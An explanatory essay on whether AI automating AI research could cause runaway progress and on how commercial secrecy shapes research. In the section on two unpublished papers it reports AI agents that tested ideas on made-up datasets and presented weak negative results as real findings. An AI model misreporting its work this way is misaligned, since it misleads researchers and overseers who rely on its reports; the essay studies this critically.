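In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a rented server of this kind to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model in 2019. The run took 24 hours and cost $672, or $3.50 per chip per hour. At that price, a group would pay about $245,000 to rent the server for a year.

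Suppose the group wants to test ten versions of a new learning method against the standard one. It trains each of the eleven five times from different random starting points, in case one good result is luck. That makes 55 runs the size of GPT-2, which would take 55 days and cost about $37,000. An ordinary research grant can cover that. The group would then know quite reliably whether the method helps a small model, but not whether the benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's did, or disappears.

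A group can do even more by starting from a model someone else has trained. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere further trained an open-weights model from Alibaba on 1,000 problems with worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $24 at Karpathy's price, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. But Alibaba had paid for the original training, and the worked solutions came from a Google model. Research like this stays cheap only as long as companies keep releasing good models. Much safety research also depends on these releases, because studying what happens inside a model requires access to its parameters.

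Universities may also have advantages over companies, such as close ties to hospitals. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, suggests that hospitals could train a shared model without handing over their patients' records. Each would train the model on its own computers and send back only the changes to the parameters, which the project would combine. This technique, called federated learning, is not perfectly private, because an attacker can sometimes work out details of the records from those changes. Klosowski runs a company in this business, so he stands to gain from the idea, but he is probably right that a hospital would rather keep its records than give them to a technology company. With little compute, a university could lead research on a better model for diagnosing a rare disease, though this would not bring the singularity any closer.

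A small group cannot train a leading model. The eight-chip server would take about 440 years to repeat Meta's training run for Llama 3.1. Renting enough chips to do it quickly would cost about $108 million at Karpathy's price, almost exactly what the Huangs' foundation had given to all its universities and institutes combined. That would pay for one run of a 2024 model, but not for the experiments developers use to decide how to set it up.

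## Whether AI doing AI research would lead to runaway progress

If AI takes over AI research, progress will presumably speed up. Whether it would run away, as I. J. Good expected, depends on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. Economists have a standard model of how research produces growth, and since 2025 several have tried to fit it to AI.

### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when the same compute does twice as much work. Let R be research effort. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Progress also gets harder as the software improves and the easy ideas run out. The model has a number for each effect:

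A′/A = kR^λ A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, and k is a constant. λ (lambda) is 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work, and lower the more they do. The higher β (beta) is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore takes

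2^(β−λ)

times as long as the last. If β is greater than λ, the doublings get slower and progress fizzles out. If λ is greater, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before.

Economists usually combine the two numbers into the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is greater than 1, doubling research effort produces more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. The table shows the results for β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes one year. Both numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

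| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 16.7 years | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | Singularity after about 15 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | Singularity after about 3.4 years |

"Singularity" here has the mathematician's meaning, a date at which A becomes infinite.

Progress looks much the same at first whether r is below or above 1. The second doubling takes 13 months with r = 0.7 and 11 months with r = 1.2. Although the two cases end completely differently, people could easily fail to notice which one they were in during the first few doublings.

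Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In the table, such an r makes software a thousand times more efficient in under 17 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University points out that even without runaway progress, a tenfold speed-up would mean society had to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The standard evidence that β is greater than zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily. AI seems to have the same problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from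 training data, which helps a great deal but only once.

However, all three cases in the table assume that ideas get harder to find, and two of them still run away. A sceptic has to show that ideas get harder to find fast enough to prevent this. For example, by Thorstad's figures, keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, which is just over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, but progress didn't run away, because chips couldn't do the research themselves.

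Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, lists published estimates of r for several kinds of software. The last row is his own.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition, a separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

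Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. The estimates are also less reliable than they appear. Tadepalli gets his figure of 1.07 by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, both measured in doublings a year. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.33 doublings), while the staff of the leading companies, his measure of research effort, grows about 2.4-fold (1.24 doublings).

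Other reasonable inputs change r by much more than it takes to turn a slowdown into a runaway. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, r is about 2.7. One of the estimates Tadepalli averages counts only the improvements that work equally well at every scale. Those come to about 9% a year, which gives an r of about 0.1. The result also depends on how research effort is measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips, adjusted for their power, grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort grew as fast as the chips rather than the staff, Tadepalli's r would fall to about 0.8.

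### How long each generation takes

Developers have to build, train and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one. The growth model leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, as if AI researchers benefited at once from every discovery they made. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*, and he shows that it largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

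He proves that a singularity needs two conditions. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth generation takes, and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Then:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must add up to a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … must grow without limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

An example from Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers run on computers whose speed doubles after two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and an infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

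If the generations instead take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their lengths also shrink towards zero. But the sum is infinite, so there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each generation.

It seems very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. Ord points out that an AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly. Better pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, takes months, and a new way of making chips takes decades. In the r = 2 example, the eleventh doubling would take 11 days. That is possible if one generation brings several doublings, but generations would still have to keep getting shorter for the singularity to arrive on schedule.

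Ord thinks progress would more plausibly go through several phases without ever reaching a mathematical singularity. It would speed up as AI replaces people and the generations get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a steady but much faster rate, then level off as the systems approach some limit. This is reassuring only if people can keep up with the steady rate, which the argument doesn't guarantee.

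### The work that AI can't do

The model also assumes that AI can do every part of research, and that enough mediocre researchers are as good as an excellent one. Tadepalli objects to the second assumption with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

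His own model divides research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it gets done on them per unit of compute. The tasks depend on each other, so a laboratory can't make up for a shortage of good experimental designs by writing more code. If L is the number of human researchers and α (alpha) is the share of tasks AI can do, research output can never exceed

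L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, infinitely fast. If σ is zero, research becomes at most ten times faster, which is the bottleneck Thorstad describes. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times the output of the human researchers alone. So Thorstad's tenfold limit depends on the assumption that no task can make up for any other.

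An intelligence explosion in this model needs both kinds of progress. Let r_E be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and r_C the number of times the ceiling doubles. The condition is

r* = min(r_E, r_C) > 1

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but overall progress is still limited by how fast people do theirs. AI can take on more and more tasks when only its capability improves, but a fixed number of AI researchers then has to cover them all.

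Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07, the figure in the table above, and r_C at 3.45. He gets r_C from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do any research task shorter than its horizon but no longer ones, and he uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to work out how much research falls on each side. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left for people.

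Both returns are above 1, so the central estimates imply an explosion, but only narrowly. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He warns that this is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the draws, which is a more reliable result. If he is right, how quickly AI gets cheaper to run matters more than how quickly it learns to do new kinds of research.

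The doubtful step is measuring a task's difficulty by its length. Deciding that a line of research is hopeless might take an experienced scientist an hour, but that doesn't make it as easy as an hour of programming. If AI lacks this kind of judgement, r_C is too high. Tadepalli's model also errs in the other direction, since it doesn't allow for an explosion driven by AI that chooses what to study much better than people do.

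Estimates in this field depend heavily on assumptions about bottlenecks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economic model in which automating only 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth, as long as the remaining human tasks never hold the others back. It considers such bottlenecks important but, like Tadepalli, finds that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough.

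### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli leaves out the limited supply of compute, which may be the most serious obstacle. AI researchers need compute both to think and to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, here called s. Let K be the compute for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human or AI. With equal weight on the two, research effort is

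R = [½K^((s−1)/s) + ½L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

If labour increases a hundredfold while compute stays the same, research effort rises about 30-fold when s is 2, because researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. When s is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and adding more labour would never make it double.

If s is greater than 1, the condition for a runaway is still that r is greater than 1. If s is less than 1, AI labour can't cause a runaway unless ideas get *easier* to find as software improves, in which case a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause one.

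Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate s from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more compute per employee if it can easily replace researchers with compute, but not if it needs the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu compared compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages and estimated s at 2.58, which means compute would not stop runaway progress.

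They then assumed instead that the relevant quantity is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. This gave an estimate for s of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results come from the same companies and years. They disagree because calculations got much cheaper over the decade while large experiments got more expensive. The leading models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose even faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. This could mean that they were switching to calculations as these became cheap, or that they were paying more for large experiments they couldn't do without.

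Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, their higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line.

The lower estimate has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute and assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. It is also unclear what the ratio is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, which would make research compute nine times as large as training compute.

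The truth may lie between the two, since small experiments were enough to show that AlexNet worked but not to reveal the value of the Chinchilla correction. More efficient software reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but companies also use it to train bigger models, so a near-full-size experiment still takes as large a share of their compute as before.

### What the companies report

The models need an estimate of how much research AI already does, and nearly all the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. The share of code is a poor measure of research speed, because engineers may accept a lot of code they would not have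 bothered to write.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, is more useful. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its research and development on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. It has not published the list of tasks or the individual scores, so outsiders can't check the figures.

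A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but slower than Tadepalli's model assumes. The share that Claude does not lead fell from about 99% to 74%, and at that pace it would halve in about 14 months. Tadepalli's calculation from time horizons implies that people's share would halve in just over three months. Putting the slower pace into his formula reduces r_C from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. These figures cover one company over six months, and "leads" may not mean quite what his model means by automation. The pace could also pick up, as usually happens in the first half of an S-curve. Still, the comparison supports Naam's complaint that tidy test tasks exaggerate how quickly AI is taking over real research.

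OpenAI's claim to have an automated "research intern" is self-reported too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI's report showing that the median researcher's spending on AI agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 a day in June and July, and then to $600 a day in August. He guesses that the sudden rise came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Researchers evidently find the agents worth using, but the chart doesn't measure what the research produced.

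METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. This estimate is the closest thing to an outside check, but it also used the company's data.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on research without relying on a company's account. They found two groups that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. For each paper, they gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question, six days, $3,000 of AI use, computing for experiments and internet access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original researchers then reviewed it as they would any other submission.

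They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like the ones the researchers had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never seriously changed course afterwards. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

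The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and not one review recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms were the same ones the human reviewers made later. The agents could find out that their research was bad but couldn't work out what to do about it, and they mostly responded by adding caveats.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

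The trial was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had worked on the question for months, while the agents had six days, and they may have preferred their own approach. Both companies have since released stronger models. Still, unlike most trials, the trial required the agents to decide what would count as an answer. Agents have beaten human experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of a GPT-2-sized model, but a computer can score every attempt at those tasks.

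AI systems have had papers accepted, including one at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025. But developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Peer review is also partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine the models and measurements into a single test by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient. If the product is greater than 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even with no more people or chips.

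They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has recently risen by 14 points a year. For AI progress to sustain itself, each additional point would have to make AI research and development at least 15% more productive, which amounts to a sevenfold increase over a year. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since companies introduced coding agents, which would make research a little over three times as productive after a year. So AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet by enough for the progress to sustain itself.

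The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Kirgis and colleagues found that engineering is the part of research AI does best, so the figure for research as a whole is probably lower. But Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising, so the test could soon give a different result. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, who worked on both this paper and the one on compute, call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

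Even if the figure passed 15%, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others. If AI nearly eliminated the resources needed for half of a training run, progress would stall until it could improve the other half too. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use.

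AI would probably help most where it is easy to check whether a change works. Software efficiency might therefore improve quickly without AI getting much better at medicine, management, or choosing research problems.

Researchers disagree about whether any measurement could show that a runaway had begun. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose that companies use records they already keep to track how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability. If that rate rises more than proportionally, a runaway is possible. Ord replies, in effect, that a singularity depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so a measurement over a short period can neither confirm it nor rule it out. He seems to be right that such measurements can't provide certainty, but he accepts that they are still evidence.

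Companies could easily provide better evidence. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model, more than all his other inputs combined. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish that rate, along with how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

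## Whether commercial incentives speed up or slow down research

AI companies have good reason not to publish how fast their software is improving or how much they spend on AI researchers, because rivals could use the figures. The hope of profit brings far more money into AI research than governments provide, but it also encourages companies to keep their results to themselves. Economists were studying this trade-off long before the AI industry existed.

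### Why companies underfund basic research

Richard Nelson set out the standard argument in 1959, and Arrow developed it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Using a discovery in a product also tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to their next job. Research is also risky, and a company that could insure itself against failure would have less reason to succeed.

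The problem is worst for basic research, whose results are mainly useful for further research. Nobody can foresee what that later research will be worth, so a company can hardly charge for contributing to it. The company profits mostly by stopping others from building on its work, which slows everyone else down.

Arrow also argued that when a field is young, nobody has strong grounds for preferring one line of work, so it is best to start many and drop the poor ones as results come in. This seems to fit AI well, but it works only if results circulate freely. He concluded that governments, or others who don't need to make a profit, should pay for much of the research. He thought individual talent mattered more than the company, and suggested research contracts with individuals who could rent the equipment they needed, much as a professor can now rent chips by the hour.

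In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), almost half a century later, Nelson still thought patents on basic science were a mistake, because fast progress needs many people with competing ideas. But he no longer thought that basic research is done without regard to practical use. At Bell Labs, William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Working out why led Shockley to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Nelson puts computer science among the fields where researchers seek both understanding and practical results, so we shouldn't expect a clear division between university science and company engineering.

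Large companies can also profit from discoveries they did not plan. DuPont's chemists found by accident that they could draw threads from a molten polymer. This led to nylon, which DuPont could use in several of its businesses. Google is in a similar position, since a better language model can improve its search engine, office software and cloud business.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) gives other reasons why technology companies did so much basic research despite the theory. The companies already had the data and computers, and letting scientists publish helped the companies recruit them. A company that gave away its software tools could later hire people who had learned to use them, or buy the start-ups those people founded. At NeurIPS in 2019, Google had 167 papers, counting shared papers as fractions, and Stanford, in second place, had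 82. Companies can have good commercial reasons to be open, but those reasons may weaken once a company's unpublished research is worth more than the goodwill from publishing it.

### When research should move to a company

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) gives a different reason for universities to do early research, which applies even if companies can protect their discoveries perfectly. It assumes that scientists will accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own work. A university can therefore pay them less, but they may switch to other projects, while a company can direct their work but has to pay them more.

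Suppose a product needs several stages of research, each building on the last. Let V be the value of completing the current stage, and p the chance that a scientist who works on it succeeds. Scientists turn out to find that work the most interesting option with probability α. If they don't, they want extra pay of z to do it anyway. Nobody knows in advance which it will be, so a company has to offer an average premium of (1 − α)z on top of the university wage, R. The expected gain from hiring one scientist is

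University: αpV − R

Company: pV − R − (1 − α)z

The company does better when

pV > z

The probability α drops out because freedom slows progress only when scientists would rather do something else, and a company has to compensate them only in those same cases.

For example, suppose the chance of success, p, is 10% and z is $150,000. If the value of completing the stage, V, is $1 million, pV is $100,000 and the research should stay at a university. If V is $10 million, pV is $1 million and a company should take over. V rises as the product gets closer, so research should move from universities to companies and never move back.

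Companies that can own early ideas may take over from universities too soon. Aghion and colleagues give an example of an eight-stage project in which universities should ideally handle the first three stages, giving the project a 7.8% chance of producing a product. If companies take over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%. Scientists are expensive for a company, so it hires only about two for the second stage and has a 20% chance of success at that stage, compared with 50% for a university. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming that academics cost nothing.

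This particular danger seems remote in AI, where companies have plenty of money for staff. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors of economics, philosophy or political science, which is $80,000 to $124,000. This gap is far larger than the 20–30% that Aghion and colleagues cite as the pay difference young biologists accept for freedom, so companies must be paying for more than lost freedom. The model also implies that companies should take over research earlier when the final product is worth more. If investors are right about the value of human-level AI, it makes sense for companies to work on very early ideas.

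A different problem in the model is closer to AI's situation. A company may have one project two stages from a product and another five stages away. Even if the distant project is worth more at university wages, it may not be worth doing at company wages, so the company puts everyone on the nearer one. At a university, some people would work on each.

The model also assumes that a university can finish one stage of research and hand it over to a company. *Study*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, reports that the computer scientist Neil Thompson doubts this. In medicine, universities can look for new drug targets at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to companies. Modern AI research is harder to divide into stages because new functions have to be built into an entire large AI system. If Thompson is right, AI research needs computing power on a company's scale earlier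 than the model suggests.

### More money and more rivals

Commercial success speeds up research mainly by paying for computers. A better model brings in customers and investors, whose money buys chips for training the next model, so the leading companies can spend billions a year on experiments. University grants don't grow in proportion to the money a professor's idea makes. Some of what the companies build also helps researchers elsewhere. University groups wrote Theano and Caffe, early software tools for training neural networks, but researchers everywhere now use PyTorch and TensorFlow, which Meta and Google developed and gave away.

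Competition can increase research effort. Arrow showed that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an inventor who sells it to a competitive industry. Suppose an invention would raise a monopolist's annual earnings from $10 billion to $15 billion. The monopolist would gain $5 billion a year, but a newcomer who used the invention to capture the whole market would gain $15 billion. This may help explain why OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, released a popular chatbot before Google did, although Google had invented the transformer.

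A standard economic model of contests shows how much effort rivals add. N companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If each spends until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, they spend in total

V(N − 1)/N

Two companies together spend half the value of the prize and four spend three-quarters, so going from two companies to four raises total spending by only 50%, while doubling the prize doubles it. The recent growth in AI spending is therefore probably due more to a growing belief that the prize is enormous than to the number of competitors.

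Commercial work also takes resources away from research. Chips that are serving customers can't run experiments at the same time, and researchers preparing a product for release have to put off longer projects. Outsiders can't easily measure how much research this displaces.

### The cost of secrecy and duplication

Rivals who keep secrets also repeat each other's work. Suppose that new results grow as the square root of research effort, so that four times the effort brings twice the results. If four equal laboratories share everything, their combined effort E produces results at the rate √E. If they share nothing, each has only its own quarter of the effort and advances at the rate

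√(E/4) = ½√E

Each therefore advances at half the pooled rate.

If the hope of owning the results raises total effort fourfold, each laboratory has as much effort as the whole pool had before, so it advances at the original pooled rate. The extra effort exactly offsets the loss from secrecy. The laboratories advance more slowly than before if effort rises less than fourfold, and faster if it rises more.

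Four equal laboratories that share nothing always need four times the total effort to match the pool, whether or not results grow with the square root of effort. The square root affects only how much more slowly each laboratory advances than the pool. If results were proportional to effort, each would advance at a quarter of the pooled rate.

AI companies can quadruple their effort fairly quickly. Tadepalli estimates that the leading companies' staff grows about 2.4-fold a year, a rate that quadruples it in 19 months. But some of this growth does not depend on secrecy. Google and Meta spent heavily on AI research and published much of it, so investors will evidently fund some research that rivals can read.

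### What companies withhold

According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. Developers offered 45 of the 2025 models through an interface that lets customers send requests to a model but not inspect its parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters several of their largest models have, how much data they were trained on or how long the training took.

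Companies probably keep somewhat fewer ideas secret than these figures suggest, because a developer can withhold its code and still explain its method in a paper, as DeepSeek has done. But companies have become more careful about which papers they publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to get permission to publish and was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer today. DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, so it evidently restricts the most valuable results rather than all research.

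Commercial interests can also discourage awkward findings. Jurowetzki and colleagues recall that in December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics research, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned.

Companies also reduce publication by hiring people who would have published elsewhere. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), a draft not yet peer-reviewed, follows about 150,000 computer scientists. To test whether a publication helps people get hired, it uses submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that makes public its reviewers' scores and even the papers it rejects.

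Authors whose papers the conference accepts are probably better researchers on average, so when Miserocchi and colleagues compared them with rejected authors, they gave more weight to rejected authors whose scores, backgrounds and careers were similar. They found that acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about three percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was strongest among students and postdoctoral researchers, so companies are recruiting people before their most productive years.

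Miserocchi and colleagues separately compared researchers who moved to those companies with researchers who moved to tenure-track university posts. After five years, the company group was publishing 46% fewer AI papers than expected based on the university group, and 65% fewer papers in the rest of computer science. They calculate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers are published each year as a result, more than six times the number Google had at NeurIPS in 2019.

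They warn that this estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers who moved to companies had been publishing faster before the move, and if some were trying to impress employers, part of the fall was a return to normal. The quality of their papers is harder to judge than the quantity, because they became less likely to publish anything that others cited but more likely to produce highly cited AI research. Jurowetzki and colleagues, using an earlier dataset, found that researchers' citations rose after a move to industry and then declined.

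A researcher with access to a company's computers may publish fewer papers but make more discoveries than before, sharing them only with colleagues. The study, like Akcigit and colleagues' work, therefore shows a loss to open inquiry but not whether research as a whole has slowed. Its six companies also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How long secrets last

If other developers could never match a secret method, models with open weights would keep falling further behind. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, from April 2026, puts the American lead over Chinese models at about seven months and attributes it to a roughly tenfold advantage in compute. It quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

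Chinese developers are less far behind than a tenfold gap in compute might lead us to expect. The world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, and estimates of the growth in software efficiency mostly run from threefold to tenfold. If leading models keep pace with both, their effective compute grows between 10-fold and 33-fold a year, and a tenfold gap amounts to a lag of 8 to 12 months. Since the actual lag is shorter, secret American methods don't seem to add much advantage.

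This calculation is rough, because the gap between two countries' total compute may differ from the gap between their best training runs. Chinese developers could also be training their models on American models' answers, which can pass on an ability without revealing the method behind it. Comparing open and closed American models would be cleaner, since their developers can buy the same chips. That comparison may soon be easier, because Amazon now has an open model called Ergo. Lambert (2026) discusses Ergo and forecasts of the gap in *Podcast #21*.

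Some secrets have not lasted long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a description of the training method. Open developers can also find good methods of their own. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training text.

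If secrets last about seven months, secrecy slows research much less than in the illustration with four laboratories. Suppose that the four together still find everything the pool would have found, and that each discovery becomes known to the others after seven months. During those months, each laboratory makes half as many discoveries as the pool would have made, so it stays about three and a half months behind where it would have been with full sharing. That delay is minor, though it could matter more if progress sped up and seven months came to mean several generations of models.

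When a company keeps a method secret, universities lose more than rival companies do. A rival may be able to reinvent the method from a few hints because it has the staff and computers to test its guesses, but a professor with eight chips often has to wait until somebody publishes.

### Concentration on one method

Companies may slow research more by all working on the same thing than by keeping secrets. Aghion and colleagues' model shows why variety matters. If ten scientists each have a 10% chance of success and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

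1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 65%

If several projects each have a 10% chance of success but all depend on the same idea, they succeed or fail together, and the probability that at least one succeeds is still 10%. Ten companies that train similar language models are closer to this case than to independent attempts, although they can still learn a lot about how to make that one method work.

Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, reviews studies that found AI research has concentrated on fewer tasks and methods, especially where company researchers are involved. Houssard then uses about 9,000 papers and the software published with them to examine whether academics have adopted companies' habits. Purely academic papers still make up most of the literature and differ clearly from those with company authors. Mixed teams lean towards industry in their questions and practices, and their papers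 and software are also more successful. Companies thus seem to influence academics mainly by working with them. But Houssard looks largely at how researchers divide their effort between papers and software, so the study is weak evidence about which learning methods they investigate.

Companies can also influence academics who never work with them. Eastwood quotes Nur Ahmed, a researcher at MIT, who worries that young academics will follow industry's benchmarks "instead of thinking about things differently". Jurowetzki and colleagues give the example of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It became the standard starting point for research on language and drew attention away from methods that needed less data and computing. However, BERT also helped small groups, who could adapt a model that they might not have been able to afford to train themselves.

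Outside critics can also influence companies. A critic of language models created the ARC-AGI tests, and companies worked hard to do well on them. Some companies also pursue ideas other than scale. In January, Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning and long-term planning. He said Google was pursuing both scale and new ideas "with maximum force", though he was sure that large models would be a key part of the final system. A rich company can fund more than one approach, but it will probably favour ideas that fit the models it already sells.

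### Chollet's five to ten years

In a June 2024 interview quoted by New Savanna (2024), François Chollet claimed that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years, and he blamed both secrecy and the hype about language models. He called these models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI. People still repeat the claim, as Afifi-Sabet did in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

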